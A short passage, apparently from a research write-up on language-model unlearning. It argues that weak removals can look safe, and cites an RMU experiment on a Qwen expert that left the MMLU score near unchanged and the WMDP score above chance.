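A weak removal, like a weak edit, can look safe because it changes little, so neighbouring facts should be checked at the same removal strength as Curie's birthplace. When Zhuang and colleagues retrained a random expert in Qwen with RMU, the MMLU score was 59.5%, almost unchanged, but the WMDP score was still 35.1%, well above guessing.
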